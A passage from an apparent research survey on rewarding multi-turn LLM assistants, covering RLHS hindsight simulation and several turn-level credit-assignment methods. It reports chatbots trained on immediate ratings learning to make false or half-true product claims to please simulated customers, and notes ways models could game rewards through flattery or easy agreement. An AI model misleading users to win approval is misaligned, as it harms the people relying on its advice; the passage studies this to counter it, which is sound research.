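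None of this compares an outcome-based reward with a reply-level one while holding everything else fixed. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO in two ways, using the same LLM judges and rubric. In one, the model wrote a single reply to the history of a real conversation, and the judges scored that reply. In the other, it held up to five exchanges with a simulated user, and the judges scored the whole conversation. They repeated the second method with different simulators.

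When simulators were only prompted to play a user, as in CollabLLM, training on scores for whole conversations worked worse than training on scores for single replies. On WildBench, the benchmark of real users' requests, the model trained on single replies won 57% to 63% of comparisons with models trained on whole conversations with these simulators. It tied with a model trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages, winning 49.3% of comparisons. But WildBench tests only one reply per conversation, so it can't measure whether a question helps later in the conversation. In full conversations with five simulated users, the model trained with the better simulator outscored the one trained on single replies with each user, by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100.

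Suh and colleagues also ran a study with 283 people, modelled on the CollabLLM study. Participants preferred the assistant trained with a basic prompted simulator to the untrained one in 50.6% of comparisons, about chance, and preferred the one trained with the better simulator in 58.1%. These results make the modest gains in the CollabLLM study less certain. They don't directly contradict it, because the model was smaller and the judges scored finished conversations instead of ones simulated ahead from each reply. In these experiments, scoring later outcomes appears to give a small advantage, which disappears when the simulated user isn't realistic enough.

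These follow-up experiments all used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so they provide little evidence of how much the largest models would gain. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes developing a complete assistant, partly through similar training on tasks in which a simulated user held back information and the model had to ask for it. The model then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations, much as CollabLLM did with the clear stories. To stop this, the developers added two graders to the reward for helpfulness. One penalised unnecessary content, including follow-up questions, and the other penalised withheld content, including "clarifying instead of answering". The unnecessary questions became less common, but the second grader penalises the behaviour that the simulated-user tasks were meant to teach.

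## Feedback given after simulated consequences

CollabLLM simulates only the conversation. That is enough when the user wants a document or a program, because the conversation produces it. But the value of advice depends on what the user does afterwards, and users usually rate advice before acting on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that such ratings reward a model for raising the user's expectations, whether or not the facts justify them. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), simulates the user's decision and its outcome before it collects feedback.

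### Foresight and hindsight value

In one example, a customer asks a shop's chatbot for a television with 8K resolution. The shop has three sets: A costs $1,021, B costs $1,816 and C costs $1,486. The chatbot has a table showing that all three have only 4K resolution, but the customer can see only the prices. A Llama 2 model trained on immediate feedback said that A and C had 8K resolution. The simulated customer chose A, pleased to save $465 over C. The same model trained on hindsight feedback said that none of the sets had 8K resolution, and the customer bought nothing.

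Liang and colleagues measure the result as a utility from −1 to 1. Buying a product without the required feature scores −1, buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product with the feature scores 1. If the customer also wants the lowest price, buying a product with the feature instead scores the lowest price among such products divided by the price paid.

The foresight value of a conversation is the utility the user expects when it ends, given what they believe by then. The hindsight value is the utility of what then happens. Training can't wait for real purchases, so RLHS estimates the hindsight value with a world model, which predicts what a decision would lead to. If U(d) is the utility of the user's decision d, then

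foresight value = E[U(d)] under the user's beliefs after the conversation

expected hindsight value = E[U(d)] under the world model's beliefs

For the television, assuming that the customer believes the chatbot and the world model is right, the values are:

| Chatbot's reply | Customer's decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C have 8K resolution | Buys A | 1 | −1 |
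| None of the sets has 8K resolution | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

An immediate rating follows the foresight value, so it favours the false reply. The hindsight value favours the honest one.

Unlike the judge in the football example, the customer knows exactly what they want and thinks about the future. But they base their prediction on facts supplied by the model they are rating, so thinking harder about the consequences wouldn't help.

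A reply should affect the hindsight value by changing what the customer decides, since that is how advice helps, but it shouldn't affect the prediction of how each purchase would turn out. When the world model is a language model, developers can keep the reply from influencing that prediction by leaving the conversation out of the model's prompt.

### From conversation to feedback

The method has four steps:

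1. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot.
2. The customer decides to buy option A, B or C, or nothing.
3. The world model supplies the outcome, such as whether the television has 8K resolution.
4. The customer gives feedback based on both the conversation and the outcome.

Liang and colleagues had a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, play the customers. To get preference pairs, they had each customer visit two stores with the same options and say which gave better service. For immediate feedback, customers made the same comparison without the third step. The researchers trained with ordinary DPO or PPO.

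The researchers tested two levels of hindsight. With partial hindsight, the customer learns roughly what a real buyer would find out about their purchase. With oracle hindsight, the customer learns everything about the outcome, including what the other options were like.

In one conversation about dishwashers, the customer wanted adjustable racks at the lowest price. Two machines had them, at $950 and $770, and the listing for a third, at $584, didn't specify. The model trained with partial hindsight replied that only the $950 machine was suitable, and the customer bought it. That purchase is worth 770/950, or about 0.81, compared with 1 for the $770 machine. But a buyer who learns only that the racks are adjustable will think the advice was good. Liang and colleagues describe the model as withholding information, but its reply was false. Partial hindsight also fails to catch the mistake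 when a chatbot talks someone out of a good purchase, because a customer who buys nothing has no product to be disappointed with.

### The theoretical argument

The main argument for hindsight feedback is that it can remove the chatbot's incentive to give users false hopes, which can raise its reward when users predict the outcome themselves. A world model may be wrong about televisions, but if it never sees the chatbot's reply, the wording of the reply can't make its predictions worse.

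Liang and colleagues also prove a theorem about how far ahead the evaluator needs to see. Suppose each step's reward lies between r_min and r_max, and rewards are discounted by γ per step. Stopping after N steps can then change the difference in value between two courses of events by at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 when N = 0, about 3.1 when N = 10 and about 0.05 when N = 50. With enough hindsight, the evaluator's choices therefore come arbitrarily close to those of someone who saw every consequence.

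The theorem assumes an evaluator who correctly adds up the rewards so far and chooses between outcomes using a formula like the Bradley–Terry model's. It bounds the error from stopping too early, but not the error from a wrong world model. In practice, looking further ahead reduces the first error but increases the second, because later outcomes are harder to predict.

### Results in simulated consultations

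In the shopping task, every product has eight features, and the chatbot's table lists each as present, absent or unspecified. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 preference pairs for each model they trained, using 10,000 for training and the rest for validation, and tested the models on 1,200 new scenarios. Simulated customers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, which the researchers rescaled to run from −1 to 1 like utility. Liang and colleagues give these results for Llama-2-7B in the first version of their paper:

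| Feedback used in training | DPO, satisfaction | DPO, utility | PPO, satisfaction | PPO, utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Oracle hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

As training on immediate feedback went on, satisfaction rose and utility fell, whereas both rose with hindsight feedback. A satisfaction score of 0.97 is about 4.9 out of 5 on the original scale. Yet a utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of these customers bought something without the feature they needed, because no purchase can count for less than −1. Under immediate feedback, PPO did significantly more harm than DPO, perhaps because it keeps producing new replies and can find more convincing ones.

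Hindsight feedback made the advice useful on average, but still far from ideal. If the three feature values were equally likely, at least one of three products would have the required feature about 70% of the time, so a perfect adviser would average roughly 0.7.

The comparison also has the same weakness as the double-turn experiment, because the immediate judge knew less about both the products and the future. A judge who could read the chatbot's feature table would have spotted the false claim about 8K resolution without waiting for a purchase. Liang and colleagues didn't test such a judge, so some or all of the gain could come from checking the facts rather than from hindsight. Hindsight has a clearer advantage when nobody can look up the answer beforehand.

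The version that Liang and colleagues published in 2026 also reports substantial improvements in restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. A diner might care how fresh a Japanese restaurant's fish is, and a student might care whether a data science course gives a certificate. These tasks have the same structure as shopping, with eight features per option, three price bands and the same three feature values. They show that the result isn't limited to televisions and dishwashers, but they don't show that it extends to decisions where even good advice can turn out badly.

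### What immediate feedback taught the models

In a follow-up, *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at the models trained on immediate feedback. They made three versions of each shopping scenario, in which the cheapest product had the required feature, lacked it, or had no information about it. Before this training, Llama-3-8B said the product had the feature in 11.8% of cases where it was absent and 20.9% of cases where the model couldn't know. After training, those rates rose to 67.9% and 84.5%.

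The researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions about the products and used the probabilities of its answers to estimate what it took to be true. These estimates stayed fairly accurate, so the model could still read the table fairly well, but what it told customers depended much less on what it took to be true. Giving it better information would therefore not have fixed the problem.

Some misleading replies contained no false statement. For example, an investment adviser can truthfully say that a fund has had strong returns but leave out its high risks. In the shopping task, the researchers estimate that this kind of half-truth lowered utility by 0.49 before training on immediate feedback and by 0.89 afterward, more than any other kind of misleading statement they measured. A customer who sees the outcome has a better chance of noticing the omission than a fact-checker who tests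 each sentence. But the study compared models only before and after training on immediate feedback, so it doesn't show whether hindsight training makes half-truths rarer.

The damage was much smaller outside shopping. Half-truths became about 8 percentage points more common across 2,400 scenarios covering 100 other assistant roles, compared with 58 points in the shopping task.

### The study with 200 people

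Because RLHS trains on simulated customers, its most important test was with real people. Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online and told each what product to look for and which feature it must have. Half consulted a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half consulted one trained with partial hindsight. Participants could ask about the feature or the price, then chose a product or bought nothing, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Afterward, participants rated the service again, and buyers said whether they would keep or return the product.

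| Measure | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows that before people knew the outcome, they rated the two chatbots almost equally, though one had often misled them. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, these first ratings had no significant correlation with utility. A developer who collected only these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest model.

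The reported p-values, as low as 4 × 10⁻⁹, overstate how much the study tested. The chatbots' replies were written in advance for only ten scenarios, so everyone who asked the same chatbot the same thing in the same scenario got the same answer. The study therefore compared the models on only ten examples each. The gap is still unlikely to be luck, because the chatbot trained on immediate feedback gave false information in eight of the ten scenarios and the other chatbot did so in none. Chance would produce such a split less than once in a thousand times.

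The participants worked from invented requirements, spent no money and took about five minutes. Real buyers might check the product page before paying, which would make a false claim less harmful and hindsight less necessary. They would also care more about the result. The "immediate feedback" came from a simulated customer who couldn't see the products' features, so the study doesn't measure how often chatbots trained on ordinary human feedback mislead people.

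### Other tests of truthfulness

The researchers also used three existing benchmarks to test models trained only on shopping conversations. On TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to elicit common falsehoods, immediate feedback lowered accuracy relative to the original model, while hindsight feedback raised it. On HaluEval, models must say whether a text contains made-up information, and guessing is right about half the time.

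| Model | Question answering | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Immediate feedback | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Immediate feedback brought the model down to about chance on two of the three tasks. Hindsight improved on the original model only slightly, by between 0.01 and 0.04.

One of TrustLLM's privacy tests asks whether particular uses of personal information are acceptable, such as a search website collecting social security numbers to rank results. The correlation between the model's answers and the benchmark's own judgements was 0.615 for the original model, 0.603 after training on immediate feedback and 0.664 after training on hindsight feedback. GPT-4 scored 0.634. It isn't obvious why better shopping advice should improve judgements about privacy, and a gain this small needs to be replicated.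 Together, the benchmarks give better evidence that hindsight feedback avoids damage than that it makes models more truthful in general.

### When the world model is wrong

In the first version of the paper, the customer is shown the "ground truth" outcome. The later version describes Llama-3.1-70B as the world model but reports the same figures. The main results may therefore reflect the effect of showing accurate outcomes more than that of showing outcomes predicted by a model.

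The later version adds a more demanding test, in which Llama-2-7B, the small model also used as the assistant, simulates the outcomes. With PPO, this change lowered utility from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

The television example suggests why a mediocre world model can be good enough. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that set A has 8K resolution with probability e. The false reply's expected hindsight value is then e − (1 − e) = 2e − 1, while the honest reply's value is still 0. The honest reply therefore has the higher value as long as the world model is right more than half the time.

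Consistent errors are more dangerous than random ones. If the world model predicted that every expensive television had 8K resolution, e would be close to 1 for those sets, and the chatbot would get a higher reward for recommending them. Hiding the conversation from the world model prevents the chatbot from causing errors, but the chatbot can still learn to exploit existing ones.

Developers sometimes can't predict a reply's outcome without giving the world model the reply itself. In shopping, the reply affects the outcome only through the customer's choice, so the world model needs only the purchase as input. But if the user asked for a business plan and then followed it, the world model would need the plan to predict how the business would do. A persuasive but bad plan could then distort that prediction as easily as it misleads the user.

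*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a system that faces this problem. One model proposes AI experiments and is rewarded according to how much a frozen language model predicts each would help, because running them all would be too expensive. The predictor has to read each proposal, so the proposing model could learn to write proposals that it overrates. The researchers ground the predictor in records of real experiments, which should make such mistakes less common. They also reuse proposals from training, with predicted gains in place of real results, which could spread the predictor's errors.

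The evaluator, Llama-3.1-70B, can also be wrong. It simulates the customer, makes the decision and rates the service, so if it accepts claims too readily or favors flattery, that bias affects every step. The conversation is also still part of its input when it rates the service after the outcome, so a charming reply might raise the rating despite a bad result.

Liang and colleagues compared this evaluator with people in ten scenarios, each judged by 30 participants. The model matched the majority's choice of store in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. But a model with only a 75% chance of matching the majority in each scenario would match all ten about 6% of the time, and comparing it with the majority doesn't show how much individuals differed. Participants also chose a store after the conversations, so the comparison tests immediate preferences more than judgements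 in hindsight. The study with 200 people is better evidence that the simulated customers were realistic enough for this task.

### Outcomes that take days or months

A shopper can find out within minutes whether a television has 8K resolution, while advice about a career or an illness may take months to prove right or wrong, and the result also depends on many other factors. If a developer simulates each piece of advice only once, good advice can therefore score lower than bad advice by chance. Averaging over many simulations reduces this noise, but it doesn't correct a world model that gets the probabilities of outcomes wrong.

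Developers could instead ask real users to rate a conversation again later. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension called BITE that does this. A user first rates a chatbot conversation on a topic such as travel or shopping. When they later open an email on the same topic with similar wording, such as a booking confirmation, the extension shows them the old conversation and asks for new ratings.

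Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 of the conversations and fell in 32. Immediate ratings miss cases like that of one participant, who relied on ChatGPT when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned from one of them that it had been repealed. But the change in trust was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), and changes in the other four measures were not significant. More than two thirds of the conversations were about homework, and an email on the same topic doesn't prove that anyone followed the advice. Being asked again may also make people more critical.

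Using past events avoids the wait for outcomes, because they are already known. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains a model to predict whether an event will happen, using only information from before a cutoff date, and rewards it based on what happened rather than on another model's guess. *ReLiveGym* (2026) lets AI agents act through weeks of replayed real events. In one of its methods, the agent gets a note after each simulated day listing its earlier commitments and how they turned out, but the note is only added to the agent's memory and isn't used to retrain the model.

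Past events work well for judging forecasts because a forecast usually doesn't change the event, but advice is meant to change what people do. Comparing two pieces of advice requires both outcomes, and if someone took a job and disliked it, the record can't show how they would have felt about the job they turned down. Simulation can supply the missing outcome, but a world model has the least evidence about choices nobody made.

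### Simulating consequences or conversation

RLHS and CollabLLM's multiturn-aware reward both score a model by what happens later. CollabLLM simulates more conversation and can check the result against a test or a reference answer. RLHS instead simulates what the user does with the conversation they already had. It is meant for advice, where there is no answer to check against until someone acts.

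RLHS doesn't test clarifying questions. In the published examples, customers state their requirements in their first message, so the chatbot has little to ask about. The paper's utility scale also doesn't penalize taking up the customer's time. The experiments therefore support waiting for consequences before giving feedback, but they provide no evidence that hindsight would teach a model when to ask.

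Suppose a shop has two 8K televisions, at $1,860 and $1,438, and a customer who can't see the prices wants the cheaper one but doesn't say so. If the chatbot recommends the more expensive one, the purchase is worth 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77. Asking whether price matters would raise this to 1. Partial hindsight might miss the difference, because in both cases the customer would learn that their television has 8K resolution. Oracle hindsight would reveal the cheaper set, so the question would get credit for leading to it.

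A developer could combine the two methods by simulating the rest of the conversation, then the purchase, then the outcome. The feedback would still cover the whole service, so training would reward useless questions along with useful ones, as it can in CollabLLM.

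## Dividing credit among the turns of one conversation

A score for a whole conversation shows whether it went well, but not which turns helped. If a model asks a pointless question, then a useful one, and then answers correctly, the final score rewards all three replies equally. Before researchers could divide the credit, they had to extend preference training beyond single replies. Two methods from 2024 did this by comparing conversations.

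### Comparing conversations

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024), Google researchers had a judge choose the better of two complete conversations that began with the same prompt. They argued that a judge often can't tell how good a move is without seeing what follows. For example, a car dealer's very high price may look like a mistake but could be part of a good strategy. Likewise, a judge may need to see later turns to tell whether a clarifying question was useful.

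The researchers' algorithm, MTPO, uses these comparisons to assign a value to each reply. This value is the probability that the conversation continuing from the reply will be preferred to a complete conversation held by a rival version of the model, minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. The researchers proved that, in a simplified setting, training converges on a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy.

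T5, an older language model, was then trained as a teacher explaining a topic to a simulated student. Training on whole lessons clearly beat training on preferences between single replies. In a second task, the model played a car dealer trying to get the highest price. Training it only on which of two conversations was better worked about as well as training it on the price itself.

*Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) introduced REFUEL, which compares conversations that are identical up to one turn. The model talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn, writes two different replies, y and y′, and continues each conversation to the end. A reward model scores both conversations. The difference between the scores, R − R′, equals on average the difference between the two replies' action values. Training then adjusts the model so that

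(1/η) · [ln(π(y)/π_old(y)) − ln(π(y′)/π_old(y′))] ≈ R − R′

Here π_old(y) is the probability of reply y before the update, π(y) is its probability afterwards, and η sets the size of the update. The better the conversation turned out after y, compared with after y′, the more likely y becomes.

REFUEL also has the model write the earlier turns itself. Single-turn methods often train on histories that another model wrote, so the trained model's own replies later lead to situations it never saw in training. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters did better after REFUEL than after DPO, especially in later turns, in tests where Llama-3.1-70B played the user and GPT-4 was the judge. In long conversations, the REFUEL-trained model also beat the larger Llama-3.1-70B.

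### One score for three turns

Suppose the model in the football example first asks whether the user also wants the final score, then asks which sport they mean, and finally names the right champion. If a right answer adds 1 point and each question subtracts 0.1, the conversation scores 0.8.

In the table, the expected score is the average score the conversation would get if the model answered at that point. The last column shows the credit GRPO would assign before rescaling if the group's average score were 0.54, the value of a guess.

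| The model's turn | Expected score before | Expected score after | Change | Credit under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the final score | 0.54 | 0.44 | −0.10 | +0.26 |
| Asks which sport | 0.44 | 0.70 | +0.26 | +0.26 |
| Names the right champion | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.10 | +0.26 |

The three changes add up to 0.26, which is how much higher this conversation scored than a guess. GRPO gives that full amount to every turn, so it encourages the pointless question as strongly as the useful one.

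This error shrinks over many conversations, because those without the pointless question score 0.1 higher on average. But a wrong final answer lowers the score by a full point, and training often compares only four or five conversations at a time, so chance variation can easily obscure a difference of 0.1.

Sometimes the final scores provide no training signal. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, trained customer-service agents with GRPO. For their 8-billion-parameter model, the conversations in 39% of the groups either all succeeded or all failed. Each conversation's score then equals the group average, so the model learns nothing from that group.

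REFUEL can isolate the effect of the pointless question by comparing it with a better first move. Suppose the model eventually asks about the sport in both conversations and then answers correctly 90% of the time. The average difference is 0.1, which is correct. But with a single continuation of each, the pointless question would score higher 9% of the time, when only its conversation ended in the right answer. CollabLLM reduces this noise by averaging several simulations within its forward window, which takes many more model calls. Several methods from 2026 are designed to get evidence about each turn with less computation.

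### Mapping the questions in advance

Zhang and colleagues, who built VagueBench, do all the simulation before training starts. Because they made each request vague by removing details, they have a list of what is missing. Their method, DialogGRPO, uses this list to build a graph of possible conversations. At each point in the graph, a strong model that is given the missing details proposes several questions, and a simulated user answers them. Each answer leads to a new point, defined by the details uncovered so far. Two orders of questioning that uncover the same details lead to the same point, so the method needs to explore it only once.

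The reward for a question is

lookahead value + α · min(number of new details, cap)

The lookahead value comes from following sampled paths through the rest of the graph. Each path's score is the coverage of its final answer minus a penalty λ for every question. Coverage measures, from 0 to 1, how well the information in the answer matches the complete request. A question that uncovers nothing gets the average lookahead value at that point minus λ. In the football example, the question about the final score would therefore rank below the one about the sport.

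The method standardises the rewards of the questions at each point and trains the model to imitate each question with weight exp(advantage/β), where a smaller β makes the weights differ more. The weights are always positive, so the model imitates even poor questions slightly. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model only to imitate the highest-scoring paths, and comparing the two models shows how much dividing the credit adds. All models in the table are Qwen3.5-27B.

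| Training | Coverage, intent-vague | Coverage, fully-vague | Coverage, complete | Asks on complete requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 1.6% |
| Imitating the best paths | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 6.4% |
| DialogGRPO without lookahead | 0.58 | 0.60 | – | – |
| DialogGRPO | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 5.2% |

Imitation provides most of the gain, and turn-level credit adds 0.04 on both kinds of vague request. If turn-level credit leaves out the lookahead value, the model does slightly worse than one that only imitates the best paths, because it favours questions that uncover a lot immediately over ones that lead to a better final answer.

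Some of the higher coverage must come from the model learning to write answers that fit the measure better, although Zhang and colleagues treat it as a direct measure of the value of asking. Coverage rose by 0.16 on complete requests, where nothing was missing, and by 0.15 on intent-vague ones. The case for asking is stronger on fully-vague requests, where coverage rose by 0.29.

They also attribute the low rate of asking on complete requests to the comparison between questions. They argue that when every available question is nearly worthless, training discourages them all. But standardising removes any weakness that all the questions share, so equally useless questions each get an advantage of 0 and a weight of 1. Since imitating the best paths kept the rate almost as low, the model probably learned when to stop asking from the examples themselves.

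The researchers also compared DialogGRPO with the released CollabLLM model, both built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. DialogGRPO asked clarifying questions on 77% of intent-vague requests and CollabLLM on 3%, yet their coverage was similar, at 0.61 and 0.59. Coverage differed more on fully-vague requests, where DialogGRPO scored 0.49 and CollabLLM 0.37. Only DialogGRPO had trained on this kind of request, so the comparison is weak evidence about which way of assigning credit is better.

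### Measuring how much the user's reply helps

CIGAsk, the method that Li and colleagues tested on questions about financial tables, scores a question by what the user's reply does for a frozen model. The gain from a question is

log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | same conversation without the reply)

Suppose the user means soccer. The frozen model gives the right club a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 without the user's reply and 0.9 with it, so asking about the sport gains ln(0.9/0.36) ≈ 0.92. If the user means American football, the gain is only 0.51, because a guess would probably have been right anyway. Asking about the final score gains nothing, because the reply doesn't change the answer. Like the value of information, the measure ignores uncertainty that doesn't affect the answer.

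Li and colleagues limit the gain to between −0.5 and 2, multiply it by 0.3, and credit it to the question that prompted the reply. They also directly reward asking when a label marks the request as ambiguous and penalize asking when the request is clear. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with each combination. F1 here measures word overlap with the correct answer.

| Added to the reward for the final answer | F1 | F1 after asking | Asks, ambiguous | Asks, clear |
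|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Information gain | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Bonus for asking | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Both | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

Rewarding information gain raises F1 by about five points with or without the bonus. It mainly improves the questions and does much less to make the model ask, because a question can't earn credit until the model tries it, and the model never asked any before reinforcement learning began. Each result comes from a single training run, but luck is less likely to explain two similar gains.

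Double-turn labels still have two weaknesses. A good question gets little reward if the frozen model can't use the reply, and a model could learn to draw hints out of the simulated user, GPT-4o, because GPT-4o had access to the user's full intent.

### Treating the next reaction as feedback

A user's next message often shows how the previous turn went. Zhao and colleagues propose Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment (FACA), which uses this signal as a reward. Their agents can send several messages and use tools, such as a booking system, before the customer speaks again. FACA treats everything between two customer messages as one turn.

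The turn gets +1 if the customer confirms something, closes the conversation or supplies information that the agent requested. It gets −1 if they ask for clarification, challenge a proposal or change their mind, and 0 if their reply is vague. The method standardises these marks across conversations at the same turn number. It then adds them to the usual GRPO credit:

credit for a turn = credit from the final outcome + 0.5 × standardised reaction

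Scoring the reactions costs almost nothing, because the simulated customer produces a private label for each message as it writes it.

Zhao and colleagues tested the agents on nine sets of customer-service tasks, in which an agent succeeds only if the database or other system ends in the correct state. They trained each version three times. Compared with rewarding only the final outcome, FACA raised average success from 34.7% to 40.6% for a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 42.5% to 52.7% for one with 14 billion.

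Two telecom sets account for 64% of the smaller model's total improvement and 97% of the larger one's. On the other seven sets, the larger model improved by an average of only 0.4 points. Telecom customers change settings on their own phones and report what happened, so their next message often shows whether the last instruction worked. In the airline and retail tasks, much of the work happens in a database that the customer can't see. Reactions therefore seem to help when the user can notice progress.

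Controls with the smaller model support this interpretation. FACA scored 39.4% in a single run, against 34.7% with no reaction credit. Crediting each reaction to the wrong turn lowered the score to 33.9%, and randomising the marks lowered it to 32.7%. The benefit therefore depends on what the user said and when, not just on giving turns different amounts of credit.

Even so, FACA wouldn't solve the problem in the football example. A user who answers the pointless question about the final score has supplied the requested information, so that question would earn +1, the same as the useful one. Accepting a wrong answer would also produce a +1, and objecting to a correct refusal would produce a −1. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a model could exploit such errors, and they limit the weight of reactions to 0.5 so that the verified outcome counts for more.

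### Tracking the user's state

Conversations meant to comfort someone have no correct answer to check, so researchers have a simulator or an LLM judge estimate the user's state after every reply. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) represents unmet emotional needs as a point with three coordinates, where the origin means the user has all the support they need. A reply's immediate reward is how much closer it moves the point to the origin. For example, moving from (3, 4, 0) to (0, 4, 0) cuts the distance from 5 to 4 and earns 1.

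MICA standardises this immediate reward and the discounted total of rewards from that turn onwards, then combines them. The turn therefore gets credit for later progress but not for earlier progress. The GRPO baseline used the same rewards but added them into one score per conversation, so the comparison tests how to divide credit when the reward information is the same. The table gives scores on EMPA, a benchmark of simulated support conversations.

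| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Immediate rewards only | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

MICA's results are some of the clearest evidence that dividing credit helps. It beat GRPO by 7.8 to 30 points, averaged over three runs. A version that used only immediate rewards achieved between two fifths and three quarters of that gain, although it also standardised the rewards differently. Using a different judge in training changed the final scores by at most 2.7 points.

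Bo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents*, simulate a few turns ahead from each candidate reply. Their method, NeMo, tracks how much better the user feels and how well they understand their situation. The reward for each is its value h turns later minus its value now:

reward = state(t + h) − state(t)

NeMo then weights the two according to what the user currently needs most, so an upset user's feelings count for more than their understanding. If one improves while the other gets worse, both count equally.

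The researchers tried windows of h = 1, 2 and 3 turns, and 2 worked best. They suggest that a one-turn window misses delayed effects, while by the third turn the user's state depends too much on the model's later replies. Using only the change between adjacent turns lowered the average state score from 79.1 to 75.4. The untrained model scored 58.9, so looking further ahead contributed less than a fifth of the total improvement. CollabLLM also uses a window of two exchanges, but partly to save computation. A hint to a student might need a longer window than a comforting remark.

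In Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, the simulated user has a level of negative emotion and a level of trust, each from 0 to 100. A turn's reward is the average of the fall in negative emotion and the rise in trust, divided by 100. Simply adding this to the credit from the final outcome would give an extra reward to every turn of a conversation in which the user's mood steadily improved. The method, CTC-GRPO, therefore subtracts the conversation's average:

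credit for a turn = credit from the final outcome + α · (turn reward − average turn reward)

The added terms sum to zero over the conversation, so they only move credit between turns. In the football example, the changes of −0.10, +0.26 and +0.10 become −0.19, +0.17 and +0.01 after subtracting their average. With α = 1, the pointless question would still receive a credit of +0.07 because the conversation succeeded. Training would discourage it only if α were above about 1.4.

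CTC-GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from −22.4 to +22.4, on a scale where 0 means the user's state hasn't changed. The score was +10.0 without subtracting the average and −4.9 without any turn rewards. When a different model simulated the user, the trained model scored +16.6, so some of the improvement was specific to the simulator used in training.

The simulators also favoured their own models. Qwen3-Max ranked third of 15 models when it played the user and eleventh when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked second when it played the user and tenth when Qwen3-Max did.

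All 15 models scored below zero in scenarios where the user pressures the model to give up a boundary. Zhu and colleagues found that some refused too rigidly, while others gave long, polite replies that didn't address the user's concern. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score in these scenarios from −21.4 to +0.2. However, the score measures only the user's emotion and trust, not directly whether the model kept the boundary.

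### Cost, known answers, noise and gaming

These experiments used different tasks, models and simulators, so the size of their gains doesn't show which signal is best. The methods differ more clearly in what they require and how they can fail.

| Signal | Extra cost | Known answer needed for turn credit | Main source of noise | How a model could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question graph (DialogGRPO) | Building the graph before training | A list of everything missing | The graph covers few of the possible conversations | Asking for several details at once |
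| Information gain (CIGAsk) | Two probability estimates per question | The correct answer | The frozen model may not be able to use the reply | Drawing out hints |
| Next reaction (FACA) | Almost none | None | The reaction may have another cause | Seeking easy agreement |
| User's state (MICA, NeMo, EIBench) | From almost none to several simulated turns per reply | None | Errors and biases in the simulator or judge | Pleasing the user |

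A signal based on a known answer is harder to game, because agreement or flattery alone can't supply a missing detail. But it limits training to requests that somebody has already completed or solved. Reactions and user states are available in a much wider range of conversations, including those where nobody knows the right answer. But they measure something close to approval, so they need another reward that checks whether the conversation achieved anything. FACA has one in its customer-service tasks, where a program inspects the final state. The emotional-support methods have no such check, because their final score comes from the same kind of estimate as their turn rewards.

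DialogGRPO saves computation by never calling the simulator during training, but the questions in its graph came from another model. If the trained model develops a habit that the graph doesn't contain, the method can't score it. The other methods score replies that the model has just written, so they can respond to new habits, but they need simulated users throughout training. Training a model with 7 billion parameters using CIGAsk took about 22 hours on eight H100 processors, and most of that work would be necessary even without calculating the information gain.

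Dividing the credit also doesn't settle how much to penalise a question for taking the user's time. DialogGRPO subtracts a penalty, λ, for each question, and CIGAsk penalises asking only when a label marks the request as clear. The turn rewards in FACA, MICA, NeMo and EIBench don't account for the user's time, so a harmless but pointless question may go unpenalised unless it affects the user's reaction or mood.

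## Rewarding questions directly and setting a price on asking

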